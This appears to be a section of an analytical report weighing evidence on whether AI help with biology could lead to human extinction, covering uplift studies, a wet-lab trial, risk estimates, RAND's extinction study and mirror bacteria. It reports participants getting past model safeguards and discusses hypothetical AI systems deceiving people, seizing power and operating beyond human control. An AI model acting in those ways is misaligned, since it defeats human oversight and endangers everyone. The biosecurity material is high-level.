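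In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave questions from the test to ten people, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology. Each person alternated between answering with AI and answering with only the ordinary internet. The figure for AI models working alone comes from *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times, May 2026).

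| Who answered | Time per question | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners with the internet | Up to 90 minutes | 5.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Expert virologists, without AI | 15 to 30 minutes | 22.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Beginners with AI | Up to 90 minutes | 27.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Recent AI models alone | Not given | 55–61% | Hindustan Times |

Beginners' scores rose more than fivefold when they used AI. The same people answered questions with and without it under the same time limit, which makes this comparison fairer than the one people usually quote, in which beginners with AI outscored virologists. In that comparison, the beginners had at least three times as long for each question, and there were only ten of them.

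The 55–61% range comes from a newspaper, but a developer has published similar figures. Reflection, a company that makes open-weight models, reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the best of 13 open models scored 56.4% on 107 questions from a revised version of the test, where experts had scored 21.1%. Reflection left out every question with an image, so the models' scores aren't directly comparable with the experts'. The scores still show that models anyone can download do far better on this kind of question than the experts did.

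Oddly, models alone score about twice as high as people using models. Part of the gap comes from the newer models being better, but even in Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model alone usually beat the beginners who had AI help. Beginners may ask poor questions or overrule good answers because they don't know the subject. If so, people who learn to use AI well could gain more than these ten did, even if the models don't improve.

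Across eight sets of tasks, AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. (The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.) AI made no significant difference on one long design exercise, where beginners scored 58% without it and 53% with it. The researchers suspect this is because they had given everyone in that exercise the key scientific paper. A mistake in the instructions complicates the scoring, but the result suggests that much of AI's value on the other tasks lay in finding the right source.

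Zhang and colleagues also report that about 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They conclude that safeguards do little to hinder misuse. That conclusion seems too strong, because many of these participants may never have triggered a safeguard, and the virology test leaves out openly hazardous material. A model might answer an exam question about a failed experiment and still refuse to help someone who wanted to cause an epidemic.

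### The Active Site trial

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. But as Righetti explained in a post for METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, it was unclear whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work. He and Active Site, a non-profit research group, ran a trial to find out.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everyone worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

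The participants had five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence that stood in for making a virus. The virus was harmless. The organisers gave them a goal for each task but no instructions, and a list of supplies that included unneeded items. They could try as often as they liked. The staff judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the top of that range, AI would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, so the trial does not rule out the ten-point rise that Righetti assumed in his model.

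The researchers had expected much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) On this analysis, there is about an 86% chance that AI helps at all, and an effect much larger than two and a half times is unlikely. They chose this method after seeing how few people had finished, so the result deserves less weight than a planned one.

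People with AI also got further before they failed. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group did better on 21 of them. On one task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of people without it, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The chatbot seems to have helped people get started. Getting further could matter for an attacker with more than eight weeks, since someone who has reached a late step may succeed on the next try.

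The trial also tested the argument about tacit knowledge, and its results offer some support to both sides. Specialists had expected the task with the 55% success rate to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the beginners managed it without a teacher or AI. This fits SecureBio's view of basic skills. However, early results on the simplest exercise, which only required accurate measuring, were so poor that the organisers added an easier standard on the second day, and 94% of the participants never completed the core sequence.

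Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Videos show the movements that written procedures leave out, so some of the knowledge that critics call tacit has been online for years. Over the weeks, the people with AI became less confident in it, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

### Bad advice and unpractised hands

AI helped so little either because the beginners were too clumsy to carry out good advice or because the advice was bad. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for the future, since better models would only fix the advice.

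In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tried to separate the two. Their team, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, went back to the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on one of the core tasks, which began with a step people could do entirely on a computer: choosing the right materials from a list and the right method for combining them.

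Of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials, the original study counted 56 as having asked for the correct ones. Only 12 completed the task. It looked as if most had failed even though they knew what to do.

The notebooks showed that many participants had asked for several materials at once, including the correct ones, but had then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used wrong materials, only four of whom the original study had counted as wrong. Another four had the right materials but used the wrong method, which left 29 who could possibly have succeeded.

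| AI group, one core task | Original count | Count from the notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made the right choices | 56 | 29 |
| Went wrong at the computer | 4 | 31 |
| Chose correctly but failed by hand | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those who chose correctly | 21% | 41% |

On the new count, more people failed because of a wrong choice than because of poor laboratory work. The models had often told them to use the wrong things. Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". This may also explain why finishing this task was the only one of 22 steps on which the AI group did worse than the internet group.

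The 41% is an upper estimate of how well beginners can do the practical work. The people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful, and nobody can tell whether the other 31 would have failed at it even with the right materials. Rodriguez and colleagues also counted only each person's last attempt, so someone who chose correctly at first, failed, and then switched to the wrong materials would count as having chosen wrongly. That would make the practical work look easier than it was.

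If better advice had led all 60 people to the right choice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. If the 31 who chose wrongly would all have failed by hand anyway, there would still have been only 12. Perfect advice on this task could therefore have left the number of successes unchanged, roughly doubled it, or had an effect in between. Beginners would still have had to complete the rest of the core sequence, where they met other difficulties.

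Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had argued that a person who needs an AI system's help cannot tell when the help is wrong. The notebooks support this claim for the models of 2025, but they also weaken her broader case. If wrong answers caused much of the failure, then missing information was part of the barrier, and that part will shrink as the answers improve.

Rodriguez and colleagues say this has already happened. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and that they handle badly worded questions much better. Torres also said in the spring that newer models seemed less likely to make this sort of plausible error. SecureBio is a party to the dispute, but its claim is believable because AI has been improving fastest at work like choosing materials at a computer. The claim does not establish how many more beginners would succeed in a laboratory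 with the better advice.

### Evidence on 2026 models

No hands-on trial of 2026 models appears to have published results yet. Active Site planned to follow up its trial late in the year, and Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. For now, the evidence on 2026 models comes from tests of what they write.

Some of these tests come closer to measuring expert judgement than multiple-choice questions do. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 real decisions from the records of working laboratories, gave AI systems everything the scientists knew at the time, and asked what experiment to run next. The best two systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria, which were based on what the laboratories actually decided. The systems were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right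 next one.

A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that a system had the relevant knowledge. An experienced scientist could supply the hint, but a beginner probably couldn't, so such a system would be much more useful to the scientist. The test is small and comes from a company. The 41% figure may understate what the systems can do, because a laboratory's actual decision is not always the only good one.

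In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks to test messier work, because earlier tests had relied on the tidy charts and images that scientists select for publication. Everyday laboratory work produces ambiguous images and conflicting results. Someone working alone would have to show these to an AI system and trust its interpretation. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

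Before releasing its Beam model, Reflection gave 20 people with no science background five hours to write a plan for a demanding piece of virology. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. An expert graded the plans against 14 criteria.

Seventeen of the 20 plans scored zero. The average was 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person, who scored 56, earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. Reflection concluded that neither model gives beginners material help.

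The study is too weak to support that conclusion. Every participant used AI, so there was no baseline for measuring uplift, and 20 people are far too few to estimate how often someone does well. If millions of people can use a model, a would-be attacker who does as well as the one outlier matters more than the many who score nothing. The study can't show whether such people are one in 20 or one in 10,000. It also can't show whether the outlier's plan would have worked, because nobody tested it in a laboratory.

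In an Anthropic test reported by Hindustan Times, biologists with doctorates worked much faster with the company's Mythos and Opus models than with the internet alone, and wrote better protocols for complex virology. Every protocol still contained errors that would have made it fail. In another test, experts used Mythos to plan a biological catastrophe, and the judges found flaws in even the best plans. The model tended to encourage unworkable ideas when it should have steered the experts away from them.

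These results are reassuring about current plans, but they are hard to extrapolate. Graders can find an error on paper, but someone in a laboratory might discover the same error when the experiment fails, ask the AI system about it, and correct it. Amodei worries about this kind of help over weeks or months, and a test that ends when the participant hands in a plan does not measure it.

### Trained people and robots

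Beginners are the easiest people to recruit for a trial, but AI may not help them most. Cassidy Nelson, who works on biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, thinks people with an advanced biology degree might be more likely to benefit. Many of them already have the practical skills, and they are probably better at spotting wrong answers. Torres says researchers still lack good data on whether AI is most helpful to laboratory scientists or to people who are very good at using AI.

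If Nelson is right, a trial in which beginners fail provides little evidence about the biologists who account for most of the risk without AI in Righetti's model. That would also affect the existential argument, because help that only trained biologists could use would make each of them more dangerous without adding millions of new attackers.

Computer hacking is a useful comparison with biology because it needs no manual skill. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* found that, among participants who completed a challenge, beginners were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though the beginners' gain was not statistically significant. The size of that gain is becoming less important in hacking because AI agents can now carry out much of an attack themselves, as they did against Hugging Face, whereas in biology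 someone still has to do the physical work.

Robots could eventually do the laboratory work as well. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments and a robotic laboratory in Boston carried them out, so no scientist had to perform them by hand. The project cut the cost of making a common research protein by 40% in six months. The savings weren't due to the model alone, because people chose the problem, set the limits and improved some of the ingredients.

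A customer of such a laboratory can buy some of the manual skill that Jia and colleagues say takes weeks to learn, and perhaps some that takes longer. The communal knowledge that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes is harder to buy, though here too the laboratory's staff supplied it. An attacker would need to get past those staff, who presumably know what their machines are making, or build a robotic laboratory, which would take more skill and money than doing the work by hand.

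### What a harmless task can show

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon to test whether AI gives people the skills to do so. It would be dangerous, and making the weapon's components for such a test would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Public trials will therefore continue to use harmless substitutes.

In some ways the Active Site trial was easier than a real attack. The participants had a working laboratory and did not have to buy anything, hide anything or avoid infecting themselves. They did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous process, and the organisers had simplified some of them. A dangerous virus may also be harder to make than a harmless one.

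In other ways it was harder. The 39 sessions come to 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. Participants could not study at home, ask a question on a forum or pay someone for advice. A determined attacker could do all of that for a year, although Righetti estimates that few would keep going so long. The trial also did not test groups whose members have different skills, and organised groups have made the most serious attempts to build such weapons.

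Even after a successful experiment, an attacker would still be far from having a weapon. The remaining work includes producing enough of the agent, keeping it stable, testing it and spreading it, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. Each stage needs different expertise and brings a new risk of contamination or failure. Both the American and the Soviet programmes had agents fail partway through. No published study has tested whether AI could help someone maintain production long enough to make a weapon at scale.

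These later stages are less of an obstacle with a contagious pathogen than with anthrax, but the attacker would still have to produce a working version and start an outbreak with it.

Forecasters seem to think the remaining obstacles are substantial. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, they predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. Hong and colleagues estimated an uplift of only 1.42 times.

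A repeat with 2026 models would be informative either way, but more so if the beginners failed. If people with a free laboratory and much better advice still couldn't make a harmless virus, it would be hard to blame the models' mistakes, and the case that practised skill is a lasting barrier would be much stronger. If a third of them succeeded, SecureBio would have been right about the laboratory work, but it would still be unclear how many of them could go on to make a weapon.

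## Whether an attack could lead to extinction or permanent collapse

Even if AI taught thousands of beginners to make a dangerous virus, extinction or permanent collapse would still depend on several other conditions. Someone would have to want a disaster on that scale, or at least not mind causing one. The attack would have to kill everyone, or enough people to bring down organised society everywhere. Any survivors and all their descendants would have to fail to rebuild. An existential risk requires all of this, but writers often give evidence for one part and assume the rest.

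Suppose *a* is the chance of a serious attack in the next century, *k* the chance that it kills everyone, *c* the chance that it destroys civilisation but leaves survivors, and *f* the chance that those survivors never recover. The existential risk is then *a* × (*k* + *c* × *f*). To use invented numbers, if *a* is 10%, *k* is 1 in 1,000, *c* is 1 in 20 and *f* is 1 in 100, the risk is about 1 in 6,700, and a third of it comes from collapse. If *f* were 1 in 10, the total would be four times as large. Someone could therefore be sure that no attack would kill everyone and still worry about permanent collapse.

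### People who wanted to kill nearly everyone

Very few groups are known to have wanted to kill most of humanity. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) names three.

Aum Shinrikyo has been described as seeking biological weapons "for the express purpose of causing extinction". But its leader taught that his followers would survive a coming apocalypse, so it is doubtful that he wanted everyone dead. The group's biological attacks killed nobody.

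Two students in Chicago founded R.I.S.E. in the early 1970s to protect nature by killing most of humanity and having a chosen few start again. Associates told the authorities, and the plot collapsed before it hurt anyone. The Gaia Liberation Front, an environmental group, argued in writing that only human extinction could save the planet and that engineered viruses could bring it about, but the group seems never to have tried.

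Three groups is probably an undercount, since people who give up early leave little trace. But of the three, only Aum had money, laboratories and trained staff, and only the Gaia Liberation Front clearly wanted no survivors.

Most people who have used biology as a weapon wanted much less than extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a risk assessment that counted 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 and 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015. Many were hoaxes or threats. The crimes killed one person, and the only fatal terrorist incident was the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* also counts the letters as the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. Its other cases include a Salmonella attack that killed nobody and was meant to influence a local election.

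Governments have killed far more people with disease. Historians record 18 cases between 1915 and 2000 in which states used, or may have used, biological weapons, and one Japanese attack on China started an outbreak that killed about 30,000 people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state had tried to build a biological weapon that could end humanity, but they fear that one might do so as a deterrent, like a nuclear arsenal. But a government would struggle to prove it had the pathogen without revealing enough for its enemies to prepare a vaccine.

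In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave almost four years after his book came out, Ord agrees that very few people want to release a catastrophic bioweapon. He says language models increase the number who could release one by speeding up a trend that was already making biotechnology easier to use, but he doesn't consider this a qualitative change in the risk.

The record suggests that far fewer attackers want to kill everyone than want to kill many people. In Righetti's model, lone attackers with AI have about a 1% chance of causing an epidemic in any year. If one in a hundred of them wanted to kill everyone, the chance of such an attacker causing an epidemic would be about 1% per century. But an attacker can't control how far a contagious disease spreads, so someone who meant to kill the people of one city might kill many millions elsewhere. Intent matters more for extinction, which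 would probably take deliberate effort beyond starting an epidemic.

### The absence of an attack so far

Nobody has publicly reported a biological attack in which AI helped someone cause mass casualties, but this rules out very little. AI models have outscored expert virologists on practical questions only since about early 2025. If the chance of such an attack had been 1% a year since then, there would have been about a 98% chance of seeing none in a year and a half. Even at 10% a year, there would have been about an 85% chance of seeing none. An attacker who started when the models became good enough might also still be preparing.

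Small, failed attempts would provide evidence sooner. Bioterrorism incidents, including hoaxes, have historically occurred about once a year, so a rise to ten a year would probably become obvious within a year or two unless the police kept most of them secret. If the rate stayed low, that would be evidence that AI isn't drawing in many new attackers. It would be weaker evidence about the rare, capable attackers who matter most for extinction, because they would try to avoid attention.

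### Ord's 1 in 30

Ord's *The Precipice* puts the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 6 from all causes. The 1 in 30 covers state weapons and laboratory accidents as well as terrorism, so it is not an estimate of the risk from chatbot misuse alone. Ord doesn't derive the number from a calculation, and he says his estimates reflect more than he could fit into the chapters on each risk, so a reader who disagrees can't tell which assumption to dispute.

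One critic lists five conditions that would all have to hold for an engineered pathogen to cause extinction this century. The probabilities below are his guesses, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold, and he says readers should not take them very seriously.

| Condition | Critic's guess |
|---|---|
| A pathogen that could kill everyone is biologically possible | 1% |
| People become able to make it within a century | 10% |
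| Someone makes it and releases it | 20% |
| The public-health response fails in every major country | 10% |
| Tests, treatments and vaccines come too late | 10% |

Together these give 1 in 500,000, about 17,000 times lower than Ord's estimate. Some of the gap exists because the critic counts only extinction, while Ord also counts permanent collapse.

The lowest guess is about biology. If humanity needs around 7,000 people to continue, a pathogen would have to cause the deaths of more than 99.9999% of the world's population. The deadliest disease that spreads readily between people kills about 90% of those it infects. More lethal diseases also tend to spread less, because people who become very ill quickly have less time to infect others. In the 2011 Dutch experiment, the altered virus spread through the air between ferrets, but none of the ferrets that caught it that way died.

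Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that no known disease combines the worst levels of spread, lethality and resistance to treatment, but point out that each extreme exists separately. Untreated rabies kills nearly everyone who develops it, while the 1918 influenza reached almost every community on Earth. They think biotechnology might one day combine such traits, even though evolution would be unlikely to. They also note that disease wiped out several species of amphibian and a species of rat on Christmas Island, and that the Western Abenaki of north-eastern America lost 98% of their population after European diseases arrived. The Abenaki still exist, and a 98% loss worldwide would leave 160 million people.

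These examples make 1% look overconfident as an estimate of what biology permits, since nobody knows the limits. But even if the first two conditions were certain, the critic's other guesses would give 1 in 500, about 17 times lower than Ord's 1 in 30. To reach Ord's figure, someone would also have to be more pessimistic about intent or defence.

The critic gives a 20% chance that someone would make and release such a pathogen, although he thinks it would need testing on many people in many places, which would be very hard to hide.

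His two guesses about defence are easier to question. Both apply to an attacker who already has a pathogen that could kill everyone, and such a pathogen would probably be hard to detect and treat. Raising both guesses from 10% to 50% would make the result 25 times as high. But humanity could survive if even one island closed its ports in time, even if every other country responded badly.

### Estimates from 1 in 50 to 1 in 600,000

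Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three methods to estimate the chance that biological weapons would cause extinction. They call the results rough approximations. The table converts the yearly figures to risks per century.

| Method | Chance in a century |
|---|---|
| Survey of people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes | 1 in 50 (by 2100) |
| Risk from research on dangerous pathogens | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
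| Pattern of deaths from terrorism | About 1 in 7,000 |
| Pattern of deaths from war | 1 in 20,000 |

The survey asked participants for their own estimates, and the median was 2% for extinction from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% for extinction from a natural one. The participants were attending a conference on global catastrophes, so they probably took these risks more seriously than most people do, and nobody had tested how accurate their predictions were. Ord's 1 in 30 is close to their 2%, but it is also a personal judgement, so the agreement is only weak support for either figure.

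For the second method, they started with an estimate that accidents in American research on especially dangerous pathogens have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic in any year. They doubled it to include deliberate misuse and multiplied by four to include other countries, which gave a yearly chance of 0.016% to 0.8%. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to an existential catastrophe, a figure they admit is "somewhat arbitrary". If it were one in 100, the estimated risk of existential catastrophe would be a hundred times higher.

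The third method assumes that deaths from terrorism and war roughly follow a power law. For biological and chemical terrorism, the chance that an attack kills more than *N* people is about *N*^−0.5, so a tenfold increase in the death toll makes an attack only about three times less likely. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is then 0.0014%. If there is one attack a year, and one in ten attacks of that size leads to extinction, the yearly risk of extinction is 1.4 in a million.

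For war, Millett and Snyder-Beattie use an exponent of 0.41, which gives about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a war kills more than 5 billion people. They then assume that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of the worst wars, and that a tenth of those would end in extinction.

Estimating the risk of a terrorist attack that kills 5 billion people requires extrapolating the power law for terrorism far beyond the evidence. The Tokyo subway attack, one of the biggest events in the data, injured thousands of people, about a millionth of that number. Over such a range, a small error in the exponent greatly changes the result. If the exponent were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the estimated risk would be about nine times lower. The formula also contains no biology. In it, a contaminated meal and a worldwide plague differ only in size, although an attacker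 could not cause a plague by contaminating more meals.

The estimates differ so much because survey respondents could include their expectations about future technology, while the other methods mostly extrapolate from the past. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that their historical models leave out what they consider the main source of future risk, which is that advanced bioweapons may become much easier to build. AI is the kind of change they had in mind, though their paper came out years before chatbots could help with laboratory work.

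They also argue that uncertainty should increase concern when the estimate is very low. Suppose someone is 99% confident that the risk is one in a million and gives a 1% chance to the survey's figure of 1 in 50. The average is about 1 in 5,000, which is 200 times the estimate the person is 99% confident in. The arithmetic is sound, but nearly all of the result comes from the survey's figure, so the result is only as good as the reasons for giving that figure a 1% chance of being right. People could use the same reasoning to make almost any frightening guess look important.

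### Thorstad on the value of reducing the risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie asked whether preventing extinction was worth the money. They assumed that spending $250 billion on better health systems would reduce the risk by 1%, and that extinction would prevent about 10 million billion years of human life, because humanity might otherwise continue at 10 billion people for 1.6 million years. On those assumptions, saving one year of life costs $31 to $1,600, even using the low risk estimate from the research-accident method.

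Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, disputes this kind of valuation. He argues that people who do these calculations often confuse the risk in one period with the risk over the whole future, ignore the other dangers humanity would still face, and neglect how populations change. He does not estimate the chance of a pandemic.

The cost estimates depend heavily on the other dangers humanity would still face. If humanity faced Ord's 1 in 6 risk in every century, it could expect to survive for about five more centuries, not 1.6 million years. Preventing extinction now would then save about 5,000 billion years of life, roughly 1/2,000 of what Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. Their cost range of $31 to $1,600 would rise to roughly $60,000 to $3 million. With the survey's much higher estimate of the risk, the cost would be only about $250, even with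 this shorter future.

Ord would answer that the danger should fall if humanity gets through the present period, and that this drop would restore most of the value. But that is a prediction about the distant future, and the case for preventing pandemics doesn't depend on it.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the problem without using probabilities. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes the method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it using nuclear war, disease and changes to the climate. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, regardless of whether it would want to. They did not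 count a disaster as extinction if enough people survived to continue the species.

They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Some people would almost certainly survive even if AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The explosions could not reach everyone, there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs did.

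Disease was harder to rule out as a cause of extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought nearly 100% lethality was probably achievable, but an attacker would also have to reach communities that would isolate themselves once they understood the danger. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study, the researchers could not determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

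The clearest threat came from gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. A few hundred million tonnes could make the planet uninhabitable, and factories can already produce such gases. The researchers called this "a true extinction threat", but they were unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. Making that much gas would take a large industry and years of concealment, so the scenario is weak evidence of what a person could do with widely available knowledge.

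The hypothesis set a demanding test, because a threat can be real even if no one can describe it conclusively, especially in a public report that leaves out dangerous details. The researchers also mainly studied one method at a time, although they recognised that an attacker might combine several. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that causing extinction would be difficult than that it is impossible.

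### Whether extinction would take an AI agent

The RAND team concluded that AI would need four things to cause extinction: the goal of killing everyone, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep operating after the people who maintained it had died. They thought extinction was implausible in all three scenarios unless someone or something deliberately tried to cause it.

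A terrorist with a chatbot might want to cause human extinction and could perhaps hide his work for a while, but he would be very unlikely to control machinery around the world. If his attack worked, he might die in it, and the data centre running his chatbot would soon lose power. Nobody would then be left to pursue communities that had isolated themselves. *Extinction of the human species* describes the same obstacle for any catastrophe, which would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children.

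RAND's conditions fit a misaligned AI system better because such a system might keep pursuing its goal for years without human help. But they don't require misalignment. Suppose an AI agent could run robots and power stations by itself, and a person who wanted everyone dead told it to carry on after he died. The agent would be doing what its user asked, so this would be misuse. Such an attack would require a system far more capable than one that explains laboratory work, and the attacker would have to keep control of it while governments and companies had similar systems.

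Public arguments about extinction often blur the distinction between misuse and loss of control, but a warning about loss of control is not evidence that misuse could kill everyone. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon of Anthropic wrote of AI that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported his warning as part of a wider alarm about rogue superintelligent AI, then explained that experts worry both about people turning AI into a weapon and about losing control of it.

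The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that an AI system wouldn't have to kill everyone at once. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's 9 million people. An AI system could similarly take power after killing relatively few people, or by manipulating them without killing anyone, and would then have unlimited time to cause extinction by any method. The Observatory also doubts that a superintelligent system would limit itself to the three methods RAND chose, and thinks such a system might hire people for the work that RAND expected robots to do.

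The comparison with Rotterdam is weaker than it sounds because the Dutch were already fighting a German army on their own soil. Killing the same share of the world's population today as died in Rotterdam would mean about a million deaths, and a terrorist who killed that many people with a disease would not rule everyone else. But the Observatory is right that RAND examined only one route to extinction. Its objection strengthens the case for worrying about misaligned AI and about people who use AI to seize power, but it does little to support the claim that one aggrieved person could end humanity with a virus.

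The RAND study suggests one route to extinction that needs no lasting agent. A population that had survived one disaster would be much more vulnerable to the next, such as a natural epidemic or a volcanic winter. An attacker could therefore cause extinction without killing everyone directly, but only if humanity were very unlucky afterward.

### Chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons

AI can explain how a chemical or nuclear weapon works, but it can't supply the huge quantities of poison or the enriched uranium that an attacker would need. Even states with nuclear weapons may be unable to cause extinction with them. Ord says there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to extinction, nor a solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilisation. He expects arsenals to grow, so this may change.

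A cyberattack would probably have to trigger something worse, such as a nuclear war, to threaten humanity. RAND considered whether AI might deceive leaders into launching a nuclear strike or break into the systems that control the weapons. According to the Observatory, RAND's study treats both as serious risks but does not consider the resulting war an extinction risk. These risks are a good reason to protect nuclear systems from hackers, whether or not such a war could cause extinction.

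### Mirror life

The weapons above leave survivors in places the attack does not reach, but mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of ordinary molecules, might not. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, and the microbes and predators that eat bacteria depend on shape too. If both failed to recognise mirror bacteria, the bacteria might infect people, animals and plants while little in nature kept their numbers down. Isolation would then be a poor defence, because the bacteria could live in soil and water and would not need people to carry them.

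In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed they would be safe. Some of them had hoped to make mirror cells. Scientists who give up their own line of research have little to gain by exaggerating its dangers, so the warning deserves more weight than most predictions of catastrophe.

*Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology*, a reply to their technical report, finds the risk plausible but distant. It points out that mirror viruses would not be a threat, and that making a synthetic bacterium is much further off than making a synthetic virus. Some antibiotics would plausibly work against mirror bacteria because the drug molecules either have no left- or right-handed form or come in both. This would help patients who could get the drugs, but nobody could treat a whole forest or ocean with them.

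Mirror life is a possible exception to the claim that misuse cannot be an existential risk, but it's a poor example of the danger from widely available knowledge. No scientist has worked out how to make mirror bacteria, so no AI system can explain the method. Anyone who made them in the near future would probably need a large team of experts, and might well be an honest researcher rather than a terrorist. AI could change this by speeding up the research itself, which is what Amodei fears.

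Prohibiting work on mirror organisms is also unusually easy to justify. A ban on most dual-use research would sacrifice large benefits, but a critic who replied to the technical report sees very limited benefits from mirror organisms and supports restricting them despite doubting the danger. Few laboratories could attempt the work, so they would be easier to monitor than the millions of people who use chatbots.

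### Whether survivors could rebuild

If a disease killed 99.99% of humanity, about 800,000 people would remain, many times the few thousand that Vermeer thinks would be enough to continue the species. Stored food would last so few people a long time. They would need to learn to farm before it ran out, but people farmed for thousands of years without electricity or engines. A disease would also leave buildings, tools, seeds and libraries intact, whereas a nuclear war would burn many of them.

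Survivors would have plenty of time to recover. A population of 800,000 growing by 1% a year would reach 8 billion in about 930 years. At 0.1% a year, which is closer to the pre-industrial rate, it would take about 9,200 years. Although that is a very long time for a civilisation, it is short compared with the one or two million years that a mammal species typically lasts. To show that a collapse would be permanent, one therefore has to show that something would keep preventing recovery, not just slow it down.

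Bostrom's easily made bomb would be one such thing, because survivors could use it again each time they rebuilt. Another would be an organism that stayed in the environment, as mirror bacteria might. A third possibility is that the population would recover but freedom or science would not, for instance because a government suppressed both indefinitely. By Ord's definition, this could count as an existential catastrophe even with billions of people alive.

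Some people also argue that industry could not restart, because the first industrial societies burned coal near the surface and miners have since taken much of the easiest supply. Survivors would still have some coal, along with charcoal, water power, scrap metal and written knowledge that the first inventors lacked. They might industrialise more slowly or differently, but scarce fuel doesn't seem enough to stop them for a million years.

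Past recoveries are encouraging but limited evidence that civilization could recover from a worldwide collapse. Europe lost roughly a quarter to a half of its people to the Black Death, and its population recovered over the following centuries. Mesoamerica may have lost 90% during the conquest and epidemics of the sixteenth century, yet people there continued to farm, trade and build cities. In both cases, most institutions survived in some form, or people elsewhere could bring new ones, sometimes by force. After a worldwide collapse, no outside society could send food and engineers or bring new institutions.

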